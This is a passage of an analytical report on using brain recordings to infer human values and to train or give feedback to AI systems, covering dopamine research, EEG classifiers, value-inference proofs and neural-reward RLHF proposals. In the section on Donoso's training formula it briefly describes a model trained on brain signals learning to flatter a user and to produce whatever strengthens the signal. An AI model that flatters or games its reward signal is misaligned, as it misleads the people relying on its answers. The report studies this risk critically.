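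In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls sharing this belief until experiments on rats contradicted it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure how much a rat likes a taste by its facial expressions.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips, a sign of pleasure, when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats ate eagerly but showed no extra signs of pleasure. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting but not liking.

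A rat's face might show only a reflex, so evidence from people matters. Drugs that block dopamine receptors lower people's ratings of how much they want more of a food or drug, but not their ratings of how much they like it. Berridge also describes patients with Parkinson's disease who took medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. At least 15% developed compulsions such as gambling or shopping, without seeming to enjoy these activities more. The compulsions typically faded when patients reduced or stopped the medicine.

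People can want something without knowing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Berridge puts this dopamine-driven "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from the ordinary sense in which the smoker wants to be healthy. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to reminders of the drug, sometimes for years. These people can then feel intense urges for a drug that they don't expect to enjoy and sincerely want to give up. Nicotine is a good example because, as Robinson and Berridge point out, it is not strongly pleasurable.

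*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts this evidence but treats it as a departure from the norm. On this view, wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and the two often separate because of illness or artificial interference with dopamine. If so, a signal of wanting may be a fair guide to what a healthy person will enjoy for lunch, but it would still be a poor guide for the smoker.

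These studies provide little evidence about the judgements people make on reflection. Their most relevant findings are about self-control, during which the lateral prefrontal cortex alters the value signal in the ventromedial region. But people can exercise self-control to pursue goals they later reject. Someone with an eating disorder may resist food with great determination and, after recovering, wish she had eaten it.

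### Reading moral reactions from EEG

Training a chatbot on brain data would require detecting what people think of a text, which is harder than detecting how much they want a snack. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), Gherman and Zander tested whether EEG could do this. They hoped readers' spontaneous brain responses might eventually supplement the ratings used in RLHF. Both worked for Zander Laboratories, which develops brain-computer interfaces.

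The researchers used questionnaires to choose students who opposed prejudice over race, gender and sexuality, so they could predict which statements the students would agree with. Eighteen students took part, and the researchers analysed data from 13. They excluded one who had not followed an instruction and four whose eye-tracking data, needed for another part of the project, was noisy.

In the moral task, participants watched 16 news clips, each about a minute long. After each clip they read ten statements, one word at a time, which the researchers had written but presented as YouTube comments. The last word of each statement determined its moral position. After a clip about the treatment of women in Iran, for example, one statement was that women there "deserve more independence" and another was that those who did not cover their heads "should be imprisoned". Participants then pressed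 a button for "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". In a separate task they judged 160 statements of common knowledge, half of them false, such as the claim that a baby cat is called a puppy.

The researchers trained a simple classifier for each person on the voltages at 64 electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after a word appeared. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They left out statements that the participant had not answered as expected.

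| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy during training | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Morally charged words and neutral words | 78% | 76% |
| True statements and false statements | 66% | 62% |
| Moral agreement and moral disagreement | 49% | 52% |

Guessing would be about 50% accurate. The training figures come from cross-validation, in which the classifier repeatedly learns from part of the training data and predicts the rest. Results were similar when the researchers removed signals from sources other than the brain, such as eye movements.

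The 78% figure is only limited evidence that the classifier detected moral processing. The neutral words, such as "should", "idea" and "fact", came from the middle of sentences. The morally charged words came at the end, after a cross on the screen, and carried more emotion and more of the sentence's meaning. The classifier could have succeeded by detecting any of these differences. Gherman and Zander acknowledge this and call the comparison between agreement and disagreement a more direct test of moral processing. In that comparison, both kinds of word came at the end, and the classifier did no better than guessing.

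The small amount of data only partly explains why the classifier averaged 52% accuracy. After exclusions, each person contributed about 29 test statements, or roughly 370 across the group. With that many, a 52% average would be very unlikely if the true accuracy were 60%, but it would be compatible with 55%. An earlier analysis of data from two other experiments also failed to distinguish moral agreement from disagreement using the brain's response to a single word. Responses to acceptable and unacceptable words did differ in those experiments when researchers averaged over many trials, so the difference may be real but too faint for EEG to detect from one word.

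Even the more successful detector would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose it misses 22% of morally charged statements and wrongly flags 22% of neutral ones, and that one statement in ten is morally charged. Out of 1,000 statements, it would flag 78 of the 100 charged ones and 198 of the 900 neutral ones, so about 28% of its 276 alarms would be correct. In the experiment, where half the words were charged, 78% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

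A correct alarm would also show only that the topic was morally sensitive. Gherman and Zander suggest that a chatbot could respond by changing its tone, but a language model can usually recognise a sensitive topic from the text alone. It cannot tell from the text whether a particular reader agrees. The EEG classifier failed to detect this too, and the researchers learned it from the readers' button presses.

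### When behaviour fits too many values

Better instruments may solve some of these problems, but a different one would remain even with perfect data. This problem is easiest to see if we first consider perfect data about behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner p turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The resulting policy π lists what the person does in each situation. So

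p(R) = π.

Suppose an observer knows a person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, and wants to infer their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any R is compatible with any π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π.

Suppose the smoker always accepts a cigarette at parties and always refuses one at home. Here are five explanations of her behaviour:

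| What she values | How she turns values into actions |
|---|---|
| Smoking at parties and not smoking at home | She does what she values most. |
| Not smoking anywhere | She does what she values most, but gives in to temptation at parties. |
| Smoking everywhere | She does what she values most, but loses her nerve at home. |
| Not smoking at parties and smoking at home | She always does what she values least. |
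| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit. |

More observation cannot show which of the five explanations is true, because they all predict exactly the same behaviour. But they imply very different ways of helping her. The friend at the party helped her if the first explanation is true, but harmed her if the second is.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the last two, even though they look absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. The first, fourth and fifth explanations need little more than a record of what the person does and a short instruction, such as "value whatever she does". A realistic explanation of a human being would be much longer, because it would have to include how strongly each bias acts and when. In one experiment, for example, people changed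 how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites. If we reverse both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly longer.

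The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a program's length depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Yet people do work out one another's values, and often agree that a friend has acted against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake.

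If the smoker sincerely says that she wants to quit and buys nicotine patches, most people would choose the second explanation. But talking and shopping are also behaviour, so a defender of the fourth explanation could say that she does these things because she values them least. The second explanation is better if we assume that sincere statements, and plans that take money or effort, are usually good evidence of what a person values. That assumption is sensible, but a developer has to build it into the AI.

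### Whether knowing the brain's algorithm helps

Donoso could reply that this is an argument for using brain data, because if behaviour fits several explanations, the obvious next step is to examine the brain.

Sometimes that would work. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money, or perhaps she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by letting him win. Two programs could produce the same call:

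- The program for money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half.
- The program for love estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below a half.

Someone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, but they would be relying on the names of its variables, such as the one for her chance of winning. Patterns of brain activity have no such names, so researchers would have to show that a particular pattern stood for the chance of winning. They could make progress by changing Alice's cards and seeing what happened to the pattern.

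Labelling values is harder. Suppose researchers know everything about two circuits in the smoker's brain. One pushes her towards smoking, with a strength of 3 at parties and 1 at home. The other pushes her away from it, with a strength of 2 everywhere. She follows the stronger push, so she smokes at parties and refuses at home.

This rules out the fixed-habit explanation, because her behaviour depends on a comparison. Two serious explanations remain. One is that both circuits express her values, and at parties she values smoking more than abstaining. The other is that only the second circuit expresses her values, and the first is a craving that gets in the way. Both explanations describe the same wiring and behaviour, and both predict the same result if a surgeon switches off either circuit.

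More information about the brain could still help people decide. If the first circuit responded to the sight of a packet even when the smoker expected no pleasure, and if she wished it would stop, most people would call the response a craving. They would be assuming that an urge is weaker evidence of what a person values when she neither enjoys satisfying it nor approves of it. They could use brain data to identify which urges fit that description, but not to decide whether to accept the assumption.

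### Ku's proposal for computing idealised values

The most explicit attempt to get from a description of a brain to a person's values is June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a philosophical theory written as computer code. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including all the adult human brains in it. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the project, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines the method:

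1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm that it implements, meaning a set of beliefs and preferences with rules for acting on them.
2. Simulate all the ways in which the person could go on to develop, and combine the values of these possible future selves into one set of idealised values.
3. Translate each person's idealised values into preferences about events in the world, so that different people's values are comparable.
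4. Combine everyone's values into a single goal for the AI.

In the first step, a decision algorithm passes only if two procedures lead to the same decision. One is to let the brain run for a moment and then translate its new state into beliefs and preferences. The other is to translate the brain's current state first and then apply the algorithm's rules. Among the algorithms that pass, Ku prefers those that summarise the brain's workings compactly and make the person's beliefs consistent and her actions sensible. Philosophers call the preference for sensible readings "charity", and the interpreter in Davidson's account of belief follows it too.

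The second step relies on higher-order preferences, which are about what to value or how to decide. The smoker might want her health to guide her decisions more than her urges do. Ku gives more weight to a possible future self that better satisfies the person's higher-order preferences. Ku gives less weight to a self whose values changed for reasons unrelated to those preferences, such as bias or mere association, and calls such changes "distortion". A future self who quit smoking after thinking about the evidence would count for more than one who came to love smoking because advertisements link it with glamour.

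This is a real answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method uses the brain's causal structure as well as behaviour and says openly what else it needs. The additions include these:

- The right reading of a brain is one that makes the person fairly coherent and rational. If a developer pressed this too far, the smoker's lapse at the party would become something she truly valued.
- A person's preferences about her own preferences have authority over her urges.
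- Some changes of mind keep her the same person in the relevant sense, while others distort her.
- There is an acceptable way to weigh her possible future selves against one another, and to weigh her values against other people's.

The method finds the smoker's higher-order preferences in her brain, but the decision to let them overrule her urges comes from the theory. One commenter on the outline asked how to recognise a distortion, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order preferences. This definition works if those preferences are clear and stable. If the smoker sometimes wants to be sensible and sometimes spontaneous, what counts as a distortion may depend on which of these preferences the algorithm treats as more basic.

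Another commenter pointed out that the method's last step ranked outcomes from best to worst but did not measure how much better one was than another. An AI therefore could not decide between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

Nobody could run the full method. Ku thinks nearly all of it is computable in principle, but warns that the amount of computation may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". In a discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku said that a practical version would make its best guess from "human-related data" instead of direct brain data. So although this proposal defines values in terms of brains, it gives developers little reason to collect brain data.

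### Greene, Berker and what brain evidence can do in ethics

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether brain scans are an exception.

In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues published an experiment in which they scanned people's brains as they thought about moral dilemmas, including two about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man. Dilemmas like the footbridge case produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than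 those like the switch case.

Greene proposed that quick emotional reactions tend to drive the judgement that pushing is wrong, while slower reasoning tends to support saving the larger number. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he used this as evidence against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. He suggested that deontological theories are largely rationalisations of emotional reactions, and that people should trust those reactions less.

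Selim Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) objects that a judgement is not wrong just because it is emotional, since emotions may be good guides to what matters. Berker thought Greene's better argument was that the reaction against pushing responds to something morally irrelevant, such as how close and personal the harm is. But a brain scan cannot show that closeness is morally irrelevant. People have to decide that by thinking about ethics, and once they have, the scans add nothing to the argument.

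In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene agreed that science cannot produce moral conclusions by itself, but replied that people often do not know what their judgements respond to, and that experiments can reveal this. In one of his studies, 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. Few people would say, when asked directly, that using a switch makes it more acceptable to kill someone. Combined with the modest moral assumption that it does not, the finding gives people a reason to doubt their reaction to the footbridge case.

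Greene's reply defends psychology well but neuroscience less well, because the trapdoor study recorded people's answers and not their brain activity. His broader argument does draw on brain research. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode, and argues that people should rely less on automatic reactions when a problem is new to them, because neither evolution nor experience has prepared those reactions for it. This argument also depends on an assumption about which problems are new in a way that matters, which brain scans can't provide. Greene and Berker disagree about how much the science contributes, but neither thinks it can establish a moral conclusion by itself.

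Brain data could help the smoker in the way Greene describes. If the data showed that her choice at the party came from an urge unrelated to pleasure or to her plans, she might decide to discount the urge and ask an AI assistant to do the same.

Even a perfect decoder would leave open whose values an AI should follow. Gherman and Zander selected students who rejected prejudice, so they could label statements in favour of women's independence as ones the students would agree with. Suppose a later team uses a perfect decoder on a man who thinks, after long reflection, that women who uncover their heads belong in prison. The decoder would identify his view correctly, but the developers would still have to decide whether to train a chatbot on it.

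## Brain signals as feedback for AI systems

A brain recording can be useful to an AI system without revealing what a person values. If someone sees a robot reach for the wrong cup, it may be enough to detect that they noticed a mistake. Several research groups have designed systems around this idea, and most follow the same steps:

1. A person watches an AI system act, for example by moving a can past a bottle.
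2. Electrodes on the person's scalp record an EEG for a second or two after the action.
3. A classifier, which has learned from earlier recordings of people watching correct and incorrect actions, estimates the probability p that the person has just noticed an error.
4. A program turns p into a reward, such as 1 − p, or uses it to correct the action straight away.
5. If there is a reward, a learning algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely, and the loop starts again.

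If the classifier assigns a 90% probability that an action looked wrong to the person, the action earns a reward of 0.1. The person does not have to press a button or say anything, so they can give feedback many times a minute without interrupting what they are doing.

### Error-related potentials

These classifiers try to detect a response called an error-related potential. It is usually a negative swing in voltage followed by a positive one, within about half a second of the mistake. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues, 2025) lists seven varieties. For example, an observation potential occurs when someone sees a machine they do not control make a mistake, and an interaction potential occurs when a machine misinterprets the person's command.

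The brain's error response indicates that something went wrong, but not what should have happened instead. If a machine can only turn left or right, an error response after a left turn means that right was correct. If it has ten options, the response rules out one and leaves nine. Reinforcement learning can cope with this because it needs only a score for each action and finds better actions by trial and error.

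People also have to notice a mistake before their brains can respond to it. *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026) proposes training that targets the positive part of the response to help people perceive subtle errors in movement. The problem is harder with a chatbot, because someone who doesn't know that a claim is false has no reason to react to it as an error. The loop would then reward the chatbot for a convincing falsehood, as ordinary ratings would.

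### Learning from recorded reactions

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects. When the arm was rewarded only for finishing the task and penalised for collisions, it never succeeded in the last third of training. It succeeded 39% of the time when the researchers added a reward based on EEG, and 54% of the time with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. The EEG classifier was between 70% and 90% accurate for most of the 12 people whose recordings the researchers used.

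This is a large improvement from a noisy signal, but none of those 12 people had watched the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues replayed EEG recordings made while they watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, so the simulated arm's movements could not have caused their reactions. To teach the arm about its own mistakes, the simulation would have had to play an error recording when the arm did something wrong, so it would already have needed a way to recognise mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from feedback as unreliable as EEG, but much weaker evidence that people's reactions can teach a robot preferences that programmers don't know how to write down.

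*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) describes a second experiment, which used the same recordings and a similar task but trained the arm for longer. The experiment added a weighted EEG reward to the task reward and varied the weight.

| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
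| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes, and the researchers think it became too cautious. But in their first experiment, the highest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best. The two experiments used different formulas for the EEG reward and different amounts of training, so a weight that works in one system may be wrong for another.

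Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues recorded EEG from people playing a version of the computer game Snake, who tried to steer by imagining a movement of the left or right hand. The players believed they were in control, but the snake followed a set path and turned the wrong way 5% of the time to provoke error responses. The fast game did not produce usable signals of imagined movement in most of the 21 people whose recordings were analysed. A learning algorithm could work out the intended direction from such recordings, but the researchers told it which turns were errors instead of detecting the errors from EEG, so the result shows what learning might achieve with a perfect error detector.

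Some researchers hope to use brain signals to detect how well an AI is performing, in addition to whether it has made a mistake. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to watch or control a robot, a lunar lander and a cartoon bird. They shone infrared light through each person's forehead to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. One model trained on these signals scored about 77% at telling good play from bad, and 72% when it also had to pick out the worst play. Most models did poorly on new people and new tasks, and the team has not yet used the signals to train an AI.

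The researchers judged each move by comparing it with the choices of ten near-optimal programs. A viewer might admire a daring move that all ten programs would have avoided, but the model would still learn to associate that viewer's brain activity with bad play. To learn what viewers approve of, researchers need to ask them.

### Correcting mistakes as they happen

Paul Weger and colleagues tested a live version of the loop in *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*. Ten people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, controlled a car in a simple racing game by making grasping movements. When the car did not do what they intended, activity appeared in the anterior insula, a region folded inside the cortex, and spread to the prefrontal cortex. For two players, a computer used brain activity to detect unwanted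 lane changes and moved the car back. Their combined results improved, although one benefited more than the other.

The newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), in *When a brain interface should undo a command*, puts the detector's performance for these two players at about 75% of errors caught and 5% of correct actions wrongly flagged. It also works out when a detector like this would be worth using. Let e be the share of actions that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the detector catches, and w the share of correct actions that it wrongly reverses. If reversing an action always turns a wrong one into a right one and vice versa, the share of wrong actions afterwards is

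e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

If a robot gets 10% of its actions wrong, a detector that corrects 75% of those errors but wrongly reverses 5% of the correct actions reduces the error rate to 7%. If the robot gets only 1% wrong, the same detector raises the error rate to 5.2%, because there are many more correct actions to reverse by mistake. The detector reduces errors only if the robot's original error rate is above w/(c + w), where c is the share of errors it corrects and w is the share of correct actions it reverses. In this example, that threshold is 6.25%.

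*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* reports results that fit this calculation. People with implanted electrodes controlled a device while a classifier monitored their motor cortex activity for signs of error, which sometimes appeared before the error was visible. Correcting the detected errors improved their success rate, especially when their control had been poor.

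False alarms do less harm when a system uses brain signals as rewards instead of instant corrections. If they are equally likely after every action, they lower every action's average reward by the same amount, so the best action still has the highest. But if a particular correct action often startles people, the AI will learn to avoid it.

### Wrong goal or wrong method

KAIST, a South Korean university, developed Neural Value Alignment with Microsoft Research Asia. The method is designed to extract more from a person's reaction than the fact that something went wrong. The researchers published it in August 2026, and KAIST announced it the following month.

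The method addresses an ambiguity in behaviour. A person who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone else, so an AI that sees only the action can mistake the goal. Even an AI that knows the person wants a drink can choose an action they did not expect, because they might reach for a cup, pick up a bottle or ask someone to bring one.

The researchers look for two kinds of prediction error, meaning a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. In their experiment, a reward prediction error occurs when the AI pursues the wrong goal, and a state prediction error occurs when it pursues the right goal in an unexpected way. The AI reconsiders what the person wants if it detects a reward prediction error, but keeps the goal and changes its method if it detects a state prediction error.

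The evidence from people is about detecting when an AI has the wrong goal or uses an unexpected method. The team recorded EEG as people watched an AI perform tasks and found different patterns for each case and for both together. They then trained a deep learning model to tell these cases apart. KAIST's announcement does not include the number of participants or the model's accuracy, so it is hard to judge how well this would work in practice.

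The evidence that the method helps an AI adapt comes from simulation. When a simulated person's goal suddenly changed, an AI that used both signals adjusted faster than one that used either signal alone or relied on behaviour. It also handled missing feedback better. This shows that the two signals would help an AI that received them, but not that a person wearing an EEG cap can supply them reliably enough.

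Even a robot that detected surprise accurately could mistake it for disapproval. Suppose a man asks a household robot for a cup, and the robot goes to the dishwasher instead of the cupboard. He is surprised, so the robot detects a state prediction error and turns back towards the cupboard. But he would have approved if he had known that the only clean cups were in the dishwasher. The robot would do better to ask him, or to wait until he has seen the result.

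"Value" in the method's name is also narrower than it sounds. An AI can know that someone wants a drink without knowing whether they think they should be drinking. Similarly, a smoker may take a cigarette and regret it the next morning.

### Feedback on pictures and text

An experiment from March 2026 came closer to measuring approval. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from ten people as they looked at AI-generated pictures and the instructions that had produced them. After seeing each picture for three seconds, participants pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with it. The best classifier predicted their answers from the EEG with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler method, a support vector machine, reached 77.9%.

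The researchers used only EEG recorded at least 0.3 seconds before the button press, to rule out that the classifier was detecting preparation for the press. Accuracy was highest between one and two seconds before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made the least difference. This is reasonable evidence that the classifier detected something about how people judged the pictures.

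It might have detected something quite narrow, though. Many of the instructions had checkable requirements, such as "seven ice cubes and three coins", so a person could be dissatisfied just because they had counted six ice cubes. Participants also rated each picture twice, and the researchers discarded pictures that a participant rated differently the second time. This made the labels more reliable but removed the uncertain cases, where Donoso hopes brain data will be most valuable. An earlier attempt to detect moral agreement from EEG, which could not rely on simple errors such as a wrong number of objects, did no better than guessing.

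The interface steers an image generator with a classifier that uses EEG to classify whether the person is satisfied. If the person is classified as dissatisfied, a second AI model criticises the picture and rewrites the instructions, and the generator tries again, up to five times. The EEG affects only whether to try again, so it gives the second model no guidance about what to change. Five people judged the results.

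| Image generator | Satisfactory first pictures | Satisfactory final pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% |

These gains are large, but they are measured against the first picture, made before any rewriting of the instructions. Better instructions could have improved the pictures without EEG. Average ratings rose steadily with each round, which suggests that rewriting helped.

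The EEG could also have helped by stopping the process at a good picture. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of being satisfactory, rewriting never improves the odds, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. With up to five retries, the final picture would be satisfactory about 71% of the time. A person using a button to accept or reject each picture would reach 95%. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the interface with a version that always rewrites five times and one that stops at random.

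Zhang and colleagues designed the interface for people who cannot easily speak or move and may be unable to press a button, which is a good reason to accept a less accurate signal. But all ten participants in the EEG experiment were healthy, so the researchers still need to test it with its intended users.

EEG may add little when an AI can already read the text a person is reading. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. They trained a decoder to choose the more positive of two sentences. The decoder was right 79.3% of the time using the text alone and 82.9% using both text and EEG. When random noise replaced the EEG, accuracy fell to 75.4%, so the recordings contained some useful information.

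Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train a small language model to write positive reviews. The model did about as well as one trained on the same number of human ratings. However, the correct answer for the decoder was always the sentence that an existing dataset labelled as more positive, even if the reader preferred the more negative one. The experiment therefore tested whether EEG helps to identify the tone of a sentence, not whether it reveals what readers want a model to write.

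### Donoso's training formula

Donoso proposes a way to use brain signals in training a general-purpose model, called reinforcement learning from human brain. It adds one term to the quantity that ordinary RLHF maximises:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ].

Here x is a user's request and y is the model's reply. E means an average over many requests and replies, and θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, which training changes to make J as large as possible. The terms inside the brackets work as follows:

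- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the reply, which it has learned from people's ratings.
- B(x, y) is a number derived from activity in a brain region associated with value, such as the ventral striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The weight α sets how much it counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary RLHF.
- The last term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives this reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have given it. If training has made a reply twice as likely, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β.

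Suppose two replies have equal penalties, so only the ratings and brain signals matter. Reply 1 has a rating score of 0.6 and a brain signal of 0.2. Reply 2 has a rating score of 0.5 and a brain signal of 0.9.

| α | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Reply 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | Reply 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | Reply 2 |

Reply 2 scores higher than Reply 1 when 0.5 + 0.9α is greater than 0.6 + 0.2α, which happens when α exceeds 1/7 (about 0.14). This threshold depends on the scale of the neural signal. If researchers doubled every value of B, it would fall to about 0.07.

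The ranking that training favours may not be the one the person would endorse. Suppose a woman asks whether her business plan is sound. Reply 1 points out that she forgot about tax, and Reply 2 calls the plan brilliant. She rates Reply 1 higher because it is more useful, but Reply 2 gives her more pleasure and produces a stronger brain signal. If α is above 0.14, training will favour Reply 2. A model trained hard on this score might also learn to produce whatever strengthens the signal.

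The same numbers could also arise if she was tired and chose Reply 1 because it was longer, while the signal reflected a real preference for Reply 2 that she would confirm the next day. In that case, the higher α would correct her mistake. The formula can't distinguish the two situations, so a developer has to choose α on other grounds.

A developer could sensibly choose α by asking raters to reconsider some of their choices after a day's reflection, then finding the value that best predicts their later answers. The developer would have to check that value on replies not used to choose it. If the best value were zero, the brain signal would add nothing useful. This approach treats the raters' later answers as the standard and uses brain data only to predict them.

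Donoso also suggests using signals of confidence to give uncertain ratings less weight. This seems safer than adding a neural reward, because a low-confidence signal could make the woman's choice of Reply 1 count for less but could not turn it into a vote for Reply 2.

Either approach would need recordings of the relevant brain activity. Donoso expects adding EEG to a rating session to cost little, but measuring a deep structure like the ventral striatum would probably require fMRI.

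Training also produces far more replies than people could read while researchers record their brain activity. Donoso therefore allows B to be a prediction from a model trained on earlier recordings. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving, with a reward based on brain responses to unexpected events on the road. But as with Meta's TRIBE v2, a prediction based only on the request and the reply would miss a doubt that one particular rater had.

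Donoso cites Zhang and colleagues' image experiment as possible early evidence for using neural signals in alignment. The experiment shows that EEG can carry some information about satisfaction, but it did not test whether training on a neural reward improves a model, because the interface only determined when to rewrite the instructions and left the AI models unchanged.

### Which claims these systems rely on

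An error detector needs only a correlation between the EEG and noticing a mistake that is reliable in the setting where people use it, so someone who rejected all five claims about the mind and brain could still build one. For example, a dualist who thinks immaterial decisions move the body could accept that noticing a mistake usually changes the EEG.

| System | What the recording has to reveal | Claims it needs |
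|---|---|---|
| Error detection for robots and games | Whether someone noticed a mistake | None in full |
| Neural Value Alignment | Whether the goal or the method was unexpected | None in full |
| EEG interface for pictures | Whether someone is satisfied with a picture | A limited readout claim, about satisfaction |
| Donoso's training formula | How much someone values a reply, beyond what their rating shows | The readout claim for values, and the training claim |

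None of these systems depends on the activity claim, because they respond to events as they happen and do not recover everything a person knows from their brain activity. They don't depend on the brain-only claim either, because the program already has information about what the person is looking at. When an error response follows a movement of the robot arm, the program treats the response as feedback on that movement, rather than inferring this from the EEG.

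The success of error detection is therefore weak evidence for more ambitious uses of brain signals. The brain's response to a sudden mistake is brief, fairly similar each time, and easy for researchers to provoke and label. A judgement about whether a reply is fair may take much longer and depend on what the reader knows, and researchers cannot label it without asking the reader. To support Donoso's proposal, researchers would have to train two models on the same ratings, add a neural reward for only one of them, and find that people who had time to reflect preferred that model's replies.

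## Brain recordings as a training target for AI models

A brain recording can also help train an AI model as a prediction target rather than a reward. Researchers can train the model to predict the recording, hoping it learns something about how people process what they hear, read or see. If the model then did better at other tasks, and behavioural data could not have produced the same improvement, that would be direct evidence for the training claim.

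### How a model learns to predict a brain

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. People listen to a story, read a text or look at pictures in a scanner.
2. The model receives the same material, and researchers save its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.
3. They fit a map, usually a set of weighted sums, that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity.
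4. They adjust the model so that the predictions improve.
5. They test the adjusted model on new recordings and on tasks that do not involve brains.

If x is the material, y the recorded brain activity, h(x) the model's internal activity and W the map, training reduces the average of

|y − W h(x)|².

Researchers who adjust only W are measuring how well the existing model predicts the brain, which is its brain alignment. Brain-tuning also changes h.

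Suppose a patch of cortex responds when a speaker mentions an animal, but a speech model's internal activity reflects only the sound of each word. "Horse" and "house" sound much alike, so no choice of W will predict the patch well. Training can reduce the error only by changing the model so that the two words produce different internal activity. The model may then do better on other tasks that depend on what words mean. But if the storytellers sounded excited whenever they mentioned animals, the model could learn to use their tone of voice instead of the meaning of the words.

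An improvement after brain-tuning could have several causes, and different comparisons rule out different ones.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| More training on the same stories, without brain data | The model only needed more material |
| The same training with shuffled recordings | The training procedure helps whatever the target is |
| The same training with another AI model's internal activity as the target | Any informative target would do |
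| Training on the same people's answers or ratings | Behaviour carries the same information |

Comparing real recordings with shuffled ones is a fairly weak test. Shuffling breaks the link between the recordings and the story, so if a model does better with the real ones, they must carry some information about the story, but that information may also be easy to get elsewhere.

### Speech models

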